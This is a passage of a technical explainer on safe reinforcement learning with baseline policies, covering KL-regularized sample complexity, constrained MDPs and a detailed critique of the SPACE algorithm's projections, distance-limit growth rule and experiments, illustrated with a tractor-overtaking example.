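The improvement comes from the penalised policy changing smoothly with the value estimates. An agent without a penalty picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a small error in the estimates can switch it to the wrong action, and the loss is as large as the error. Under a KL penalty, a small error shifts the action probabilities only slightly. Since the agent is at the maximum of its penalised objective, where the slope is zero, the loss is proportional to the square of the error divided by β. A hundred times as much data makes the estimates ten times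 as accurate, which makes the loss ten times smaller without the penalty and a hundred times smaller with it.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, works out the exact rate for a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. What Liu counts is those simulated transitions. The target is a policy within ε of the best penalised score, from every starting state. In plain words, once the required error is smaller than β, the pull reduces the data by a factor of β/ε. In symbols, the learner needs

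Õ( SAH³/(ε·max{ε, β}) + SAH ) transitions,

where H is now the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and rewards lie between 0 and 1. No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors, as long as ε is at most of the order of the smaller of H and H²/β. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is a hundred times smaller than without a penalty.

That formula doesn't include the baseline, so a very good baseline and a very bad one give the same saving, as long as both allow every action. The fast rate therefore can't come from any information the baseline contains about the task. It arises because the pull changes the target to one that is easier to reach, and a stronger pull moves the target closer to the baseline. Liu shows that, before any training, the baseline's penalised score is within H³/(8β) of the best possible.

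In the reckless driver example, a policy can come close to the best penalised score and still drive dangerously. If we ignore the cost limit, the untrained baseline is within 0.005 of the best penalised score at β = 10. A learner that needs an accuracy of 0.01 can therefore use the baseline without any training, and it will overtake on the blind bend 70% of the time.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. They count the transitions in that set, and their target is again the best penalised score. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and nudges it after every observed transition. Adding only the pull gives a 1/ε rate, but with a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β), which for 20 steps and β = 1 is about 10^182. Their better algorithm also lowers the estimates of actions that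 the data rarely contain, and never lets a later update reduce an estimate it has already reached. That removes the exponential factor and leaves

Õ(H⁷SAC_β/(βε)) transitions.

C_β is also a coverage coefficient, but for the best penalised policy. In the crippled 20-step task, with data collected by the baseline, C* is infinite but C_β is finite because the penalised policy, like the baseline, avoids the missing action. The theorem holds and the learner converges quickly, but to a policy that never succeeds.

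A designer could limit the exponential factor of the simpler algorithm by choosing β of the order of H². Hao and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since with a strong enough pull "the learning problem can become trivial" and the baseline may reach the required accuracy without any data. For 20 steps, β = 420 reduces the factor to e, about 2.7. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, the untrained baseline is then within 0.12 of the best penalised score, on a task with returns of up to 20.

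The same reservation applies to imitation without a reward signal. In adversarial imitation, one part of the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the expert scores higher than the learner, and another part trains the learner to close that gap. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add a KL pull toward a reference policy and a penalty on large rewards. They count N expert recordings and K online episodes, and prove that the remaining gap is at most

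Õ(1/K + 1/N)

for fixed penalty weights. The gap is the one in the penalised game between learner and reward function. Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that the rate doesn't carry over to the ordinary difference between expert and learner. For that difference, an expert who sometimes varies their actions can require on the order of 1/ε² recordings. And even a gap of zero in ordinary imitation only means matching the expert, so it would be no comfort if the expert drove like the racing driver.

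We can estimate how much data the pull saves when the goal is the ordinary optimum. Let D be the total divergence KL(π* ‖ π_B) over an episode. By the bound on lost reward, a learner within ε of the best penalised score is within ε + βD of the ordinary optimum. Setting β = ε/D makes the two terms equal, and Liu's leading term becomes SAH³·min{1, D}/ε². The fast rate is lost, since the data needed again grows as 1/ε², but the pull still saves a factor of 1/D if D is below 1. Otherwise it saves nothing. Liu also finds that the saving disappears for a baseline that chooses uniformly at random.

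The 20-step task shows how different this saving is from the saving over blind search:

| Baseline right at each step | Attempts per success | D (nats) | Saving from the penalty's smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | none |
| 90% | 8.2 | 2.1 | none |
| 99% | 1.2 | 0.20 | about 5 times |
| 99.9% | 1.02 | 0.02 | about 50 times |
| 90%, but never at one step | no success | infinite | none |

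The last column is only a rough guide, because Liu's theorem covers discounted tasks with a simulator that can start from any state. Still, a mediocre baseline helps mainly by leading the agent to useful states. The smoothness of the penalised objective saves data only when the baseline is already close to optimal in every state.

### If the baseline breaks the cost limit

Coverage doesn't depend on whether the baseline is safe. With a cost limit, the data need to cover the best policy within that limit. In the tractor example, that policy waits nine times in ten and the reckless driver waits only one time in ten, so C* is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The reckless driver's data still contain the right manoeuvre, so a learner can find it.

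To record 100 examples of waiting, the reckless driver has to make about 1,000 decisions, and 700 of them will be blind overtakes, when the limit would have allowed 100. None of the fast-rate theorems accounts for these overtakes. Liu's theorem still applies with a fixed cost multiplier and rescaled rewards, but it bounds the number of samples, not the number of collisions.

If violations during training are harmless, as in a simulator, the cost limit adds little to the data needed. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses no baseline and needs Õ(SAH³/ε²) episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε. That matches the best possible rate for a task without a limit. If the final policy must respect the limit exactly, the number rises to Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)), where ζ is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays.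 In both cases, the learner may try unsafe policies during training.

Staying safe while learning requires some prior knowledge. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that a learner that knows neither the costs nor the effects of its actions can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. The usual remedy is to give it a policy that is already safe.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner has a baseline policy with a known expected cost, c₀, strictly below the limit, h_C. The learner runs only this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and h_C. It then chooses the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it uses over K episodes has an expected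 cost above the limit. Its regret, the total return it gives up during training compared with the best safe policy, grows only as √K/(h_C − c₀).

If the learner knows c₀ but not the policy that achieves it, the same paper guarantees only that total violation stays below a constant that doesn't grow with K. This total is a lenient way to count collisions, because episodes under the safety limit offset episodes over it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) instead sums the excess at each step without letting safer steps offset it, and assumes only that some unknown safe policy exists. It also allows violations during exploration and limits their total.

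Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, start from a safe policy and an upper bound b on its cost. Before each episode, the learner flips a weighted coin to decide whether to run the safe policy or a candidate it wants to learn about. If w is a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and is above the limit, the safe policy runs with probability

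(w − h_C) / (w − b)

which brings the average to the limit. The important quantity is the safety margin, d = h_C − b. Suppose the candidate overtakes blind 70% of the time and the limit is 10%. A safe driver who never overtakes blind has a margin of 0.1, and the candidate can run in one episode out of 7. A safe driver who does it 9% of the time has a margin of 0.01, and the candidate can run in only one out of 61.

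Zuo and Stradi therefore have the learner first search for a safer policy than the one it was given, then use it as the new fallback. If d is the given policy's margin and ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve, regret over T episodes is Õ(√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)), and no algorithm that stays within the limit can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A small d then causes a one-off delay instead of slowing all of training. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √T/d, the rate without the search.

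These algorithms need a safe policy, such as the bus driver's, and proof that its cost is strictly below the limit. They place no requirement on its return. A baseline that violates the constraint, such as the racing driver's, doesn't qualify, however well it covers the best safe policy.

The racing driver can still be the candidate. In the tractor example, the learner could let the reckless driver take one decision in seven and a driver who never overtakes blind take the rest, which would keep the average violation rate at the limit. Collecting the reckless driver's 1,000 decisions would then take 7,000 decisions in all and still involve about 700 blind overtakes. The coin flip makes the violation rate acceptable by spreading the violations out. To reduce their number, the learner has to stop using the reckless driver as soon as it has learned what it needs.

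## When no safe policy lies close to the baseline

If the designer penalises distance from the baseline, a large enough penalty on unsafe actions will still move the learner away from a reckless baseline. A hard limit on distance applies however large that penalty is. If every safe policy lies beyond the limit, the learner can't be safe and stay within it, however long it trains.

### Two thresholds in the tractor example

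The baseline overtakes blind with probability 0.70, waits with probability 0.10 and follows with probability 0.20. The cost limit is 0.10. We also impose a hard limit on the policy's divergence from the baseline, KL(π ‖ π_B) ≤ h_D.

The divergence has two parts. One depends on how often the driver overtakes blind, and the other on how the driver divides the remaining decisions between waiting and following. The closest safe policy overtakes blind exactly 10% of the time and keeps the baseline's one-to-two split between waiting and following, which makes the other part zero. That policy is (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), and its distance from the baseline is

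0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.79 nats

When h_D is below 0.79 nats, no allowed policy is safe, so the cost multiplier λ would keep rising forever. At h_D = 0.5, for example, even the safest allowed policy overtakes blind 22% of the time.

As we calculated earlier, the best safe policy is 1.78 nats from the baseline. Between 0.79 and 1.78, safe policies exist but the best one is out of reach. The best available policy uses up the whole distance allowance, so we can find it by solving for the probability w of waiting:

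0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + w ln(w/0.1) + (0.9 − w) ln((0.9 − w)/0.2) = h_D

Its reward is 0.28 + 0.6w.

| Distance limit h_D (nats) | Overtake blind | Wait | Follow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.79 | no safe policy | | | |
| 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
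| 1.78 or more | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 |

Raising the distance limit 0.2 nats above the safety threshold recovers half of the lost reward. Above 1.78 nats, the limit no longer reduces reward. The earlier penalty of β = 1 produces the same policy as a hard limit of 0.83 nats, and β = 0.1 produces the same policy as a limit of 1.75 nats.

The safety threshold depends only on how often the baseline overtakes blind. It is 0.12 nats if the baseline does so 30% of the time, 2.4 nats at 95%, and infinite if it always does. Over an episode with ten such bends and the same average limit, the threshold rises tenfold, to 7.9 nats. A designer who doesn't know the baseline's cost therefore can't tell in advance whether a given h_D leaves any safe policy.

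### Ways out of the conflict

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the conflict by assuming that the learner starts with a set of policies already known to be safe with some margin. It proves that, with high probability, these policies stay in the learner's estimated safe set throughout training.

A different approach checks safety state by state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. A car going too fast to stop before a wall is in an infeasible state. The method also sets a hard limit on KL divergence from the baseline, the policy that collected the data. But the definition of feasibility considers all policies, so a state can be feasible even if no policy near the baseline is safe there.

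The designer can also rank the constraints by priority. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) study a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians without exceeding a maximum acceleration. When a pedestrian appears close by, the car may be unable to do both. Their method keeps a constant penalty weight on the pedestrian constraint and lets the weight on the acceleration constraint shrink during training. For convex problems in which the priority constraint can be satisfied, they prove that the method satisfies it first, then minimises the violation of the other constraint, and only then imitates the demonstrator as closely as possible.

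The demonstrator in their experiment hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. The ranked method reduced this to 0%, while giving both constraints equal weight only reduced it to 14%. With the acceleration limit alone, collisions rose to 31%, because the car could no longer brake hard enough. Though only a toy experiment, it shows that a secondary limit can make an imitator more dangerous than the demonstrator.

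In the tractor example, ranking safety above distance would select the policy 0.79 nats from the baseline, with a reward of 0.46. This policy is safe, but it exceeds the distance limit by as little as possible, which leaves no room to pursue reward. The learner can get a higher reward only if the distance limit grows.

### Projecting back onto the safe set

SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), an algorithm by Yang, Rosca and colleagues, was the first full treatment of this problem. It builds on two earlier algorithms that did not use a baseline policy.

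*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm that looks for the best policy that satisfies a cost limit within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. If the current policy is far enough over the cost limit, no policy in the trust region is safe. CPO then ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

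*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) handles reward and safety in separate steps. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost. It then projects the result onto the safe set, moving to the closest policy that satisfies the cost limit. The projection always has a solution as long as some safe policy exists, so the learner can recover from a violation while still pursuing reward. *CSPO* (2026) points out a drawback of this simple approach, which is that PCPO restores safety only after the reward step.

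On four simulated tasks, PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Its worst-case guarantee is much weaker. If the current policy is safe, the next one satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ h_C + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average change in cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one action and the old one afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's step size of δ = 0.0001, the guaranteed excess is up to 140 times ε_C. If the current policy is already unsafe, the bound grows with the size of the violation.

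### The three steps of SPACE

SPACE adds a projection toward the baseline between PCPO's two steps. In the formulas, the advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward, divergence or cost is expected after action a in state s than after an average action of the current policy, π_k. The formulas average the advantage over states that π_k visits and actions that the new policy chooses.

1. Find the policy π_{k+1/3} that maximises E[A_R(s, a)] while its average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ.
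2. Find the policy π_{k+2/3} closest to π_{k+1/3} for which J_D(π_k) + E[A_D(s)]/(1 − γ) ≤ h_D.
3. Find the policy π_{k+1} closest to π_{k+2/3} for which J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ h_C.

The expressions on the left in steps 2 and 3 use data collected by the old policy to predict the new policy's distance and cost. Small policy updates keep these predictions reasonably accurate.

The cost projection comes last because a later projection can undo an earlier one. Suppose h_D = 0.5 in the tractor example. Projecting onto the cost limit gives the policy that overtakes blind 10% of the time, but then projecting toward the baseline would raise that to 22%. With the cost projection last, the learner ends at 10% and exceeds the distance limit instead.

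Solving these problems exactly for a neural network would take too long, so SPACE replaces the return and both limits with straight-line approximations around the current weights θ_k. Let g, a and c be the gradients of return, distance from the baseline and cost with respect to the weights. Let b = J_D(π_k) − h_D and d = J_C(π_k) − h_C be the current excesses over the two limits. The update is then

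θ_{k+1} = θ_k + u F⁻¹g − μ_D L⁻¹a − μ_C L⁻¹c

μ_D = max(0, (u aᵀF⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a))

μ_C = max(0, (u cᵀF⁻¹g + d) / (cᵀL⁻¹c))

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the action probabilities, and u = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) sets the length of the reward step. "Closest" means closest in KL divergence when L = F, and closest in the weights when L is the identity matrix. Each correction is zero if the reward step already satisfies the corresponding limit.

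The straight-line approximations also introduce error. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, 2025) addresses this error by bounding how much a change in the weights can change a safety measure, and projecting each update onto a region that the bound certifies as safe. SPACE relies on small steps instead of such a bound.

### The shortcut in the update

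The closed form above does not carry out steps 2 and 3 in succession. In the appendix that derives it, Yang, Rosca and colleagues project the policy from step 1 onto the cost limit, not the policy from step 2, in order to save computation. They then add the two corrections together. An exact succession of projections would take account of how the move toward the baseline changes cost:

μ_C = max(0, (u cᵀF⁻¹g + d − μ_D aᵀL⁻¹c) / (cᵀL⁻¹c))

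The extra term links the two limits. If moving toward the baseline raises cost, as it typically does with a reckless baseline, aᵀL⁻¹c is negative and the exact cost correction is larger than SPACE's.

A made-up network with two weights illustrates the difference. Let F and L be identity matrices, a = (1, 0) and c = (−0.6, 0.8), so moving one unit toward the baseline raises cost by 0.6. The policy starts 0.5 over the distance limit and 0.1 over the cost limit, and the reward step adds (0, 0.5) to the weights.

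| | Weights | Excess distance | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After the reward step | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After SPACE's summed corrections | (−0.20, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After exact successive projections | (−0.02, −0.14) | 0.48 | 0 |

SPACE's update leaves the policy three times as far over the cost limit as it was at the start, whereas exact projection puts it on the limit, as step 3 requires. Including the missing term also seems to add little computation, since it needs only one product of two vectors that the algorithm has already calculated.

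Repeating the update doesn't remove the problem if the gradients and h_D stay fixed, because the reward step and the two corrections eventually cancel out at a policy 0.225 over the cost limit. With a cautious baseline, moving closer to it lowers cost, so the shortcut's error leaves the policy below the limit.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) finds a similar weakness in projections that are not updated. The method alternates one imitation step with several safety steps, which move a network's actions toward the nearest safe ones. Its guarantee requires recalculating those safe actions at every safety step, unless the network can represent the original targets exactly. On a simulated racing task, the method cut the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1%, although the conditions for the guarantee did not hold there. The paper attributes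 the gain to the data the safer policy collected during training.

### How the distance limit grows

SPACE starts with a small h_D and raises it whenever an update has made things worse. If J_C(π_k) > J_C(π_{k−1}) or J_R(π_k) < J_R(π_{k−1}), then

h_D ← h_D + v (J_C(π_k) − h_C)²

with v = 10 in the experiments. Rising cost may mean that the region around the baseline contains no safe policy. Falling return may mean that the region is too small to contain a good one. Some other algorithms respond to rising cost in the opposite way and pull the learner closer to the baseline.

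Suppose the driver overtakes blind 20% of the time, up from 18% at the previous update, and h_D is 0.53 nats. Cost has risen, so h_D grows by 10 × (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.10, to 0.63 nats, which is still below the threshold of 0.79.

The same rule makes up for the faulty cost correction in the two-weight example. Cost rose from 0.10 above the limit to 0.30 above it, so h_D grows by 10 × 0.30² = 0.90. That is more than the remaining excess distance of 0.30, so the next update makes no correction toward the baseline. The cost correction then acts alone and, in the straight-line model, puts the policy exactly on the limit. SPACE's safety therefore depends on the growth of h_D as well as on putting the cost projection last.

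The rule never lowers h_D, so a burst of unsafe behaviour early in training, or a single noisy measurement, permanently weakens the baseline's influence. The increase also depends on the units of cost, so it can be very large. In the car-racing game, which has a limit of five brakes, an agent that brakes ten times would increase h_D by 10 × 5² = 250 nats, when its starting value was only 5. After one large violation, almost any v effectively removes the distance limit, which may be one reason why Yang, Rosca and colleagues found that the choice of v made little difference.

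When cost is exactly at its limit, the rule adds nothing to h_D, even if return is falling. For example, a driver held at h_D = 0.80 overtakes blind 10% of the time and earns 0.49. A wider region would let the driver earn up to 0.82, but the rule increases h_D by 10 × 0² = 0. The rule therefore does not encourage exploration when a safe learner most needs it.

In practice, measurement noise would cause some growth. If the measured cost is typically off by 0.02, each trigger adds about 0.004 nats, and the driver needs roughly 245 triggers to get from 0.80 to 1.78. Each trigger adds more when the policy is well below the cost limit, because the rule squares the gap and so ignores its sign. At zero cost, each fall in return would add 0.10 nats.

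### Does the lemma show that the growth is enough?

Yang, Rosca and colleagues support the rule with a lemma that if h_D grows by at least O((J_C(π_k) − h_C)²), the region around the baseline will contain a policy exactly on the cost limit. O(x) means "at most some constant times x", so the strength of the lemma depends on the constant. The proof doesn't give a constant that would make a fixed v sufficient.

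Let π_lim be a policy whose cost is exactly at the limit. For a single decision, the increase in distance needed to reach it is

KL(π_lim ‖ π_B) − KL(π_k ‖ π_B) = KL(π_lim ‖ π_k) + Σ_a (π_lim(a) − π_k(a)) ln(π_k(a) / π_B(a))

The proof bounds KL(π_lim ‖ π_k) from below by a term proportional to the squared cost gap, then absorbs the remaining sum, the cross term, into the same O(·). But the cross term can have either sign, and near the cost limit it shrinks in proportion to the gap rather than its square.

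Suppose the driver overtakes blind 20% of the time and still waits and follows in the baseline's ratio. The required increase is then 0.26 nats, of which 0.22 comes from the cross term and only 0.04 from KL(π_lim ‖ π_k), but the rule adds only 0.10. If the driver overtakes blind 11% of the time, the required increase is 0.030 nats and the rule adds 0.001. A v of 26 would be enough in the first case and about 300 in the second, and the v needed would keep growing as the driver approached the limit.

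Suppose the driver always takes the safest policy that h_D allows. Each increase in h_D makes the driver safer but reduces return, which triggers another increase. Starting from 20%, the driver still overtakes blind 11.8% of the time after ten increases and about 10.3% after a hundred. So the region approaches the safe set without reaching it. An excess of 0.3 percentage points may not matter in practice, but the lemma guarantees that the region and the safe set overlap after a single increase.

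With a cautious baseline, the cross term can be negative. If the learner's policy has become unsafe, the nearest safe policy lies back toward the baseline, and h_D does not need to grow.

Even without the cross term, a lower bound can show that some growth is necessary, but not that a particular amount is enough. When the learner starts at the baseline, the cross term is zero. The learner has to move 0.60 of probability away from blind overtaking. By Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use to relate changes in probability to KL divergence, this requires a distance of at least 2 × 0.60² = 0.72 nats. A limit of 0.75 meets that requirement, but the region contains no safe policy until the limit reaches 0.79.

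The lower bound in the proof has a further problem. It comes from a result of Achiam and colleagues that includes the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The proof drops this term. The term would be zero for the old policy's own actions, but it is generally negative for a safer policy's. Without it, the required distance is at least

(1 − γ)⁴ (J_C(π_k) − h_C)² / (2γ²ε_C²)

Suppose the driver meets the same bend at every step and starts from the baseline. For a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of 40 nats, which is false because 0.79 nats is enough. For a far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99, the lower bound is only 0.00005 nats, which is too small to be informative.

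The proof also treats h_D as the current policy's distance from the baseline. In the algorithm, h_D is a stored limit, and the policy can be farther from the baseline than this limit because the cost projection comes last. An increase calculated from the policy's actual distance may then be too small when SPACE adds it to the stored limit.

A growing limit can still be useful, because a large enough h_D will include a safe policy if one exists at a finite distance. But the lemma doesn't establish that SPACE's rule makes h_D large enough, or how soon. A designer who can estimate the baseline's cost could instead calculate a rough threshold in advance, as in the tractor example, and start h_D above it.

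### What the convergence theorem covers

Yang, Rosca and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of SPACE converges. It minimises f(θ), the negative of the return, over weights that lie in both C₁, the set that satisfies the cost limit, and C₂, the region around the baseline. The theorem assumes that

- the gradient of f is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly;
- C₁ and C₂ are closed, bounded and convex, with diameters of at most H;
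- C₁ and C₂ overlap.

With suitable step sizes, the algorithm then reaches an ε-first-order stationary point in at most O(ε⁻²) updates. For the version with KL projections, this is a point θ* in both sets where

∇f(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) ≥ −ε for every θ in both sets

Judging by the slope at θ*, no move within the two limits would improve the return by more than ε. Making ε ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many updates.

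The theorem assumes that C₂, the set of policies near the baseline, overlaps the set of safe policies, which may not be true. In the tractor example, the theorem doesn't apply when the limit on divergence from the baseline is below 0.79 nats. It also assumes that C₂ stays fixed, but SPACE enlarges C₂ during training.

Convexity means that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The safe policies in the tractor example form a convex set of probabilities, but the safe weights of a neural network generally don't, because the average of two safe sets of weights can be unsafe. Yang, Rosca and colleagues single out the bound on the diameters as "too strong" in practice and leave its improvement to later work. The bound matters because a smaller H gives a larger guaranteed improvement per update. They take this as support for starting with a small h_D, but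 a small region is also more likely to exclude every safe policy.

The proof covers exact successive projections, whereas the experiments use the summed corrections. In the proof, the order of the projections also depends on which set the current policy is in, so the cost projection does not always come last.

The theorem also states that every update before the stationary point improves the return, but this can't be true from every starting point. The reckless baseline earns 0.82, and no safe policy earns more, so an update that starts there and ends on the cost limit cannot improve the return. The guarantee requires at least that the starting policy satisfy both limits.

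A stationary point can also be a poor policy. At h_D = 0.80, the driver who earns 0.49 has found the best policy within both limits, and this outcome satisfies the theorem. Yang, Rosca and colleagues acknowledge that h_D may never grow enough for the region to include the optimal policy. They suggest running SPACE several times, using the policy from each run as the baseline for the next.

This works well in the tractor example. If the driver who earns 0.49 becomes the new baseline, a second run with the same limit of 0.80 nats can reach a reward of 0.815, close to the best possible 0.82. The new baseline is already safe and waits 35% of the time instead of 10%, so the best safe policy is only 0.85 nats away. But if the original baseline never waits, its successors will never wait either.

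## What happens with slow, unsafe and human baselines

The theory does not settle whether a slow baseline or a dangerous one hurts more in practice. Yang, Rosca and colleagues tested this directly with SPACE. They trained the same learner with a cautious baseline, a reckless one, one close to the cost limit and one built from a person's driving, and repeated each experiment five times.

### Seven tasks and four kinds of baseline

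| Task | What earns reward | What counts as cost | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather (point robot) | Collecting green apples | Each red apple | 0.5 |
| Gather (ant robot) | Collecting green apples without falling over | Each red apple | 0.2 |
| Circle (point robot) | Moving fast around a wide circle | Each step outside a safe strip | 5 |
| Circle (ant robot) | Moving fast around a wide circle | Each step outside a narrower strip | 5 |
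| Traffic grid | Fast traffic | A light that stays red for more than 7 seconds | 0 |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles getting through a merge | Human drivers stuck below 5 m/s for more than 10 seconds | 0 |
| Car racing | Covering the track quickly | Each use of the brakes | 5 |

The point robot slides across a flat surface, and the ant is a simulated robot with legs. In the circle task, reward and safety can conflict sharply. The circle has a radius of 5, but the ant must stay in a strip that extends 1 unit to either side of a line through the circle's centre. An ant that ran the whole circle would be outside this strip about 87% of the time, which is roughly 436 violations in a 500-step episode, compared with a limit of 5.

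The limits of zero in the traffic tasks are also hard to meet. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a limit of zero stopped policies from learning anything on a pen-handling task and on simulated walking robots, so the experiments used 0.1 instead.

Yang, Rosca and colleagues trained the cautious, reckless and near-limit baselines with a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm. The cautious baseline has a cost of about zero and the reckless one has a cost above the limit, though how far above is unclear. The settings table lists the limits given here, but the description of the experiment gives 0.5 for both gather and circle. A circle baseline with a cost of 3, for example, would exceed a limit of 0.5 but not a limit of 5.

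SPACE had five main competitors. One of them, PCPO, uses no baseline, so comparing it with SPACE shows what the baseline contributes. The other four add an imitation penalty to CPO or PCPO, with a weight that is either fixed or meant to decrease.

### A cautious baseline and a reckless one

SPACE was within the cost limit by the end of training with either baseline. On the gather and circle tasks, reward rose faster early in training with the reckless baseline and faster later with the cautious one. Yang, Rosca and colleagues attribute the early advantage to the reckless baseline's higher return. They think the cautious baseline helps more later because it lies inside the safe set, where the learner can exploit it safely.

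A baseline seems to help most with what the learner cannot yet do. The appendix shows that on both point-robot tasks, the untrained policy's cost is above the limit, and the cautious baseline helped it get within the limit quickly. On both ant tasks, the untrained policy is already safe and mainly needs more reward. The reckless baseline should help more there, and on ant gather it did raise reward faster at around update 200 of 1,500.

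Despite this early advantage, the learner reached the same final reward with either baseline on both ant tasks, because the growing distance limit had let it move away from the baseline. The type of defect therefore affected how fast SPACE learned these tasks, but not its final reward.

### Twenty minutes of human driving

For the car-racing baseline, a person played the game for 20 minutes with the arrow keys. The player was told to stay in the lane but did not know about the limit on braking. Yang, Rosca and colleagues then trained a policy on the recording with DDPG, an algorithm that can learn from stored experience.

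The resulting baseline had a return of about 5, while SPACE and PCPO both reached at least 40. The returns are discounted with γ = 0.99, so the first 200 steps of an episode carry about 87% of the weight.

Despite this poor baseline, SPACE learned to drive well. The divergence between its policy and the human baseline fell early in training and rose later. At a return of 40, SPACE had accumulated a third as many violations as PCPO had at the same return. This is the paper's best evidence that a baseline with very low return can still make learning safer.

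The driving experiment is weaker evidence about human teachers. An algorithm that learns from rewards can combine the good parts of different recordings, so the baseline could outperform the player even without interacting with the game, contrary to what Yang, Rosca and colleagues argue. It can also do much worse than the player if it overestimates actions that the recordings lack. The return of 5 may therefore reflect DDPG's difficulties with a small, fixed dataset more than the player's driving. The baseline also won't necessarily violate the braking limit just because the player didn't know about it, since a car that barely moves needs little braking.

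### When the baseline holds the learner back

The same human baseline was harmful when the weight β on the imitation penalty was fixed. With β = 1, the versions of CPO and PCPO that used this penalty failed to improve reward and had more violations than SPACE. In car racing, their divergence from the baseline kept falling, so training was moving the policy toward a human driver with a return of 5.

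However, the comparison shows only that a fixed pull of 1 was too strong. A weaker fixed pull might have done much better. In the tractor example, a pull a tenth as strong avoided almost all of the loss in reward.

A fixed distance limit can also reduce reward. On ant circle, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with a growing limit as with a fixed one. On point gather, fixing the limit made no difference. The policy moved closer to the baseline throughout training on that task, so it probably had little need for a larger limit.

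The starting value of the limit mattered less. Yang, Rosca and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 25 on ant circle and car racing, and average reward and cost were similar. But in car racing, the standard deviation of reward across runs was six times as large with a starting limit of 1 as with 25. They suggest that a learner far outside a small region needs a large correction, for which the straight-line approximations are inaccurate, so the policy zigzags. This variation matters to an engineer who trains only one policy.

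With pretraining, the learner first imitated the baseline until it earned about the same reward, then trained on reward with no further pull toward the baseline. On point circle, ant gather and ant circle, the policy stayed safe but its reward rarely improved. On point gather, its return never rose above the baseline's, though SPACE's did. In car racing, it eventually matched SPACE's reward, but more slowly and with more violations.

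Yang, Rosca and colleagues attribute this to low entropy, meaning the pretrained policy had too little randomness left to discover better actions. This explanation is plausible for the Gaussian policies they used, which draw each action from a bell curve. Suppose the pretrained policy's average steering value is 0, which is straight ahead, and a better turn needs a value of at least 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy makes such a turn in about 16% of its decisions, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it does so only about once in 3.5 million. Pretraining again with extra randomness would test the explanation.

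*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) starts with a rule-based driving controller, which always gives the same action in the same situation, and adds randomness to its choices. A KL penalty keeps the learner near this randomised controller early in training and gradually relaxes so that the learner can surpass it. The learner also trains on stored experience that includes the controller's own driving.

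### A fading rule that does not fade

Two of SPACE's competitors were supposed to reduce their pull weight during training. Their printed rule is

β_{k+1} = (β_k)^p, with 0 < p < 1

and the paper gives the weight as 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the pull never weakens.

Changing the weight's starting value would not fix the rule. With p = 0.9, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.54 after one update and keeps rising toward 1. A weight of 10 falls toward 1 but no further, and is still 1.3 after 20 updates. Multiplying the weight by 0.9 at each update would have reduced it from 1 to 0.12 after 20 updates.

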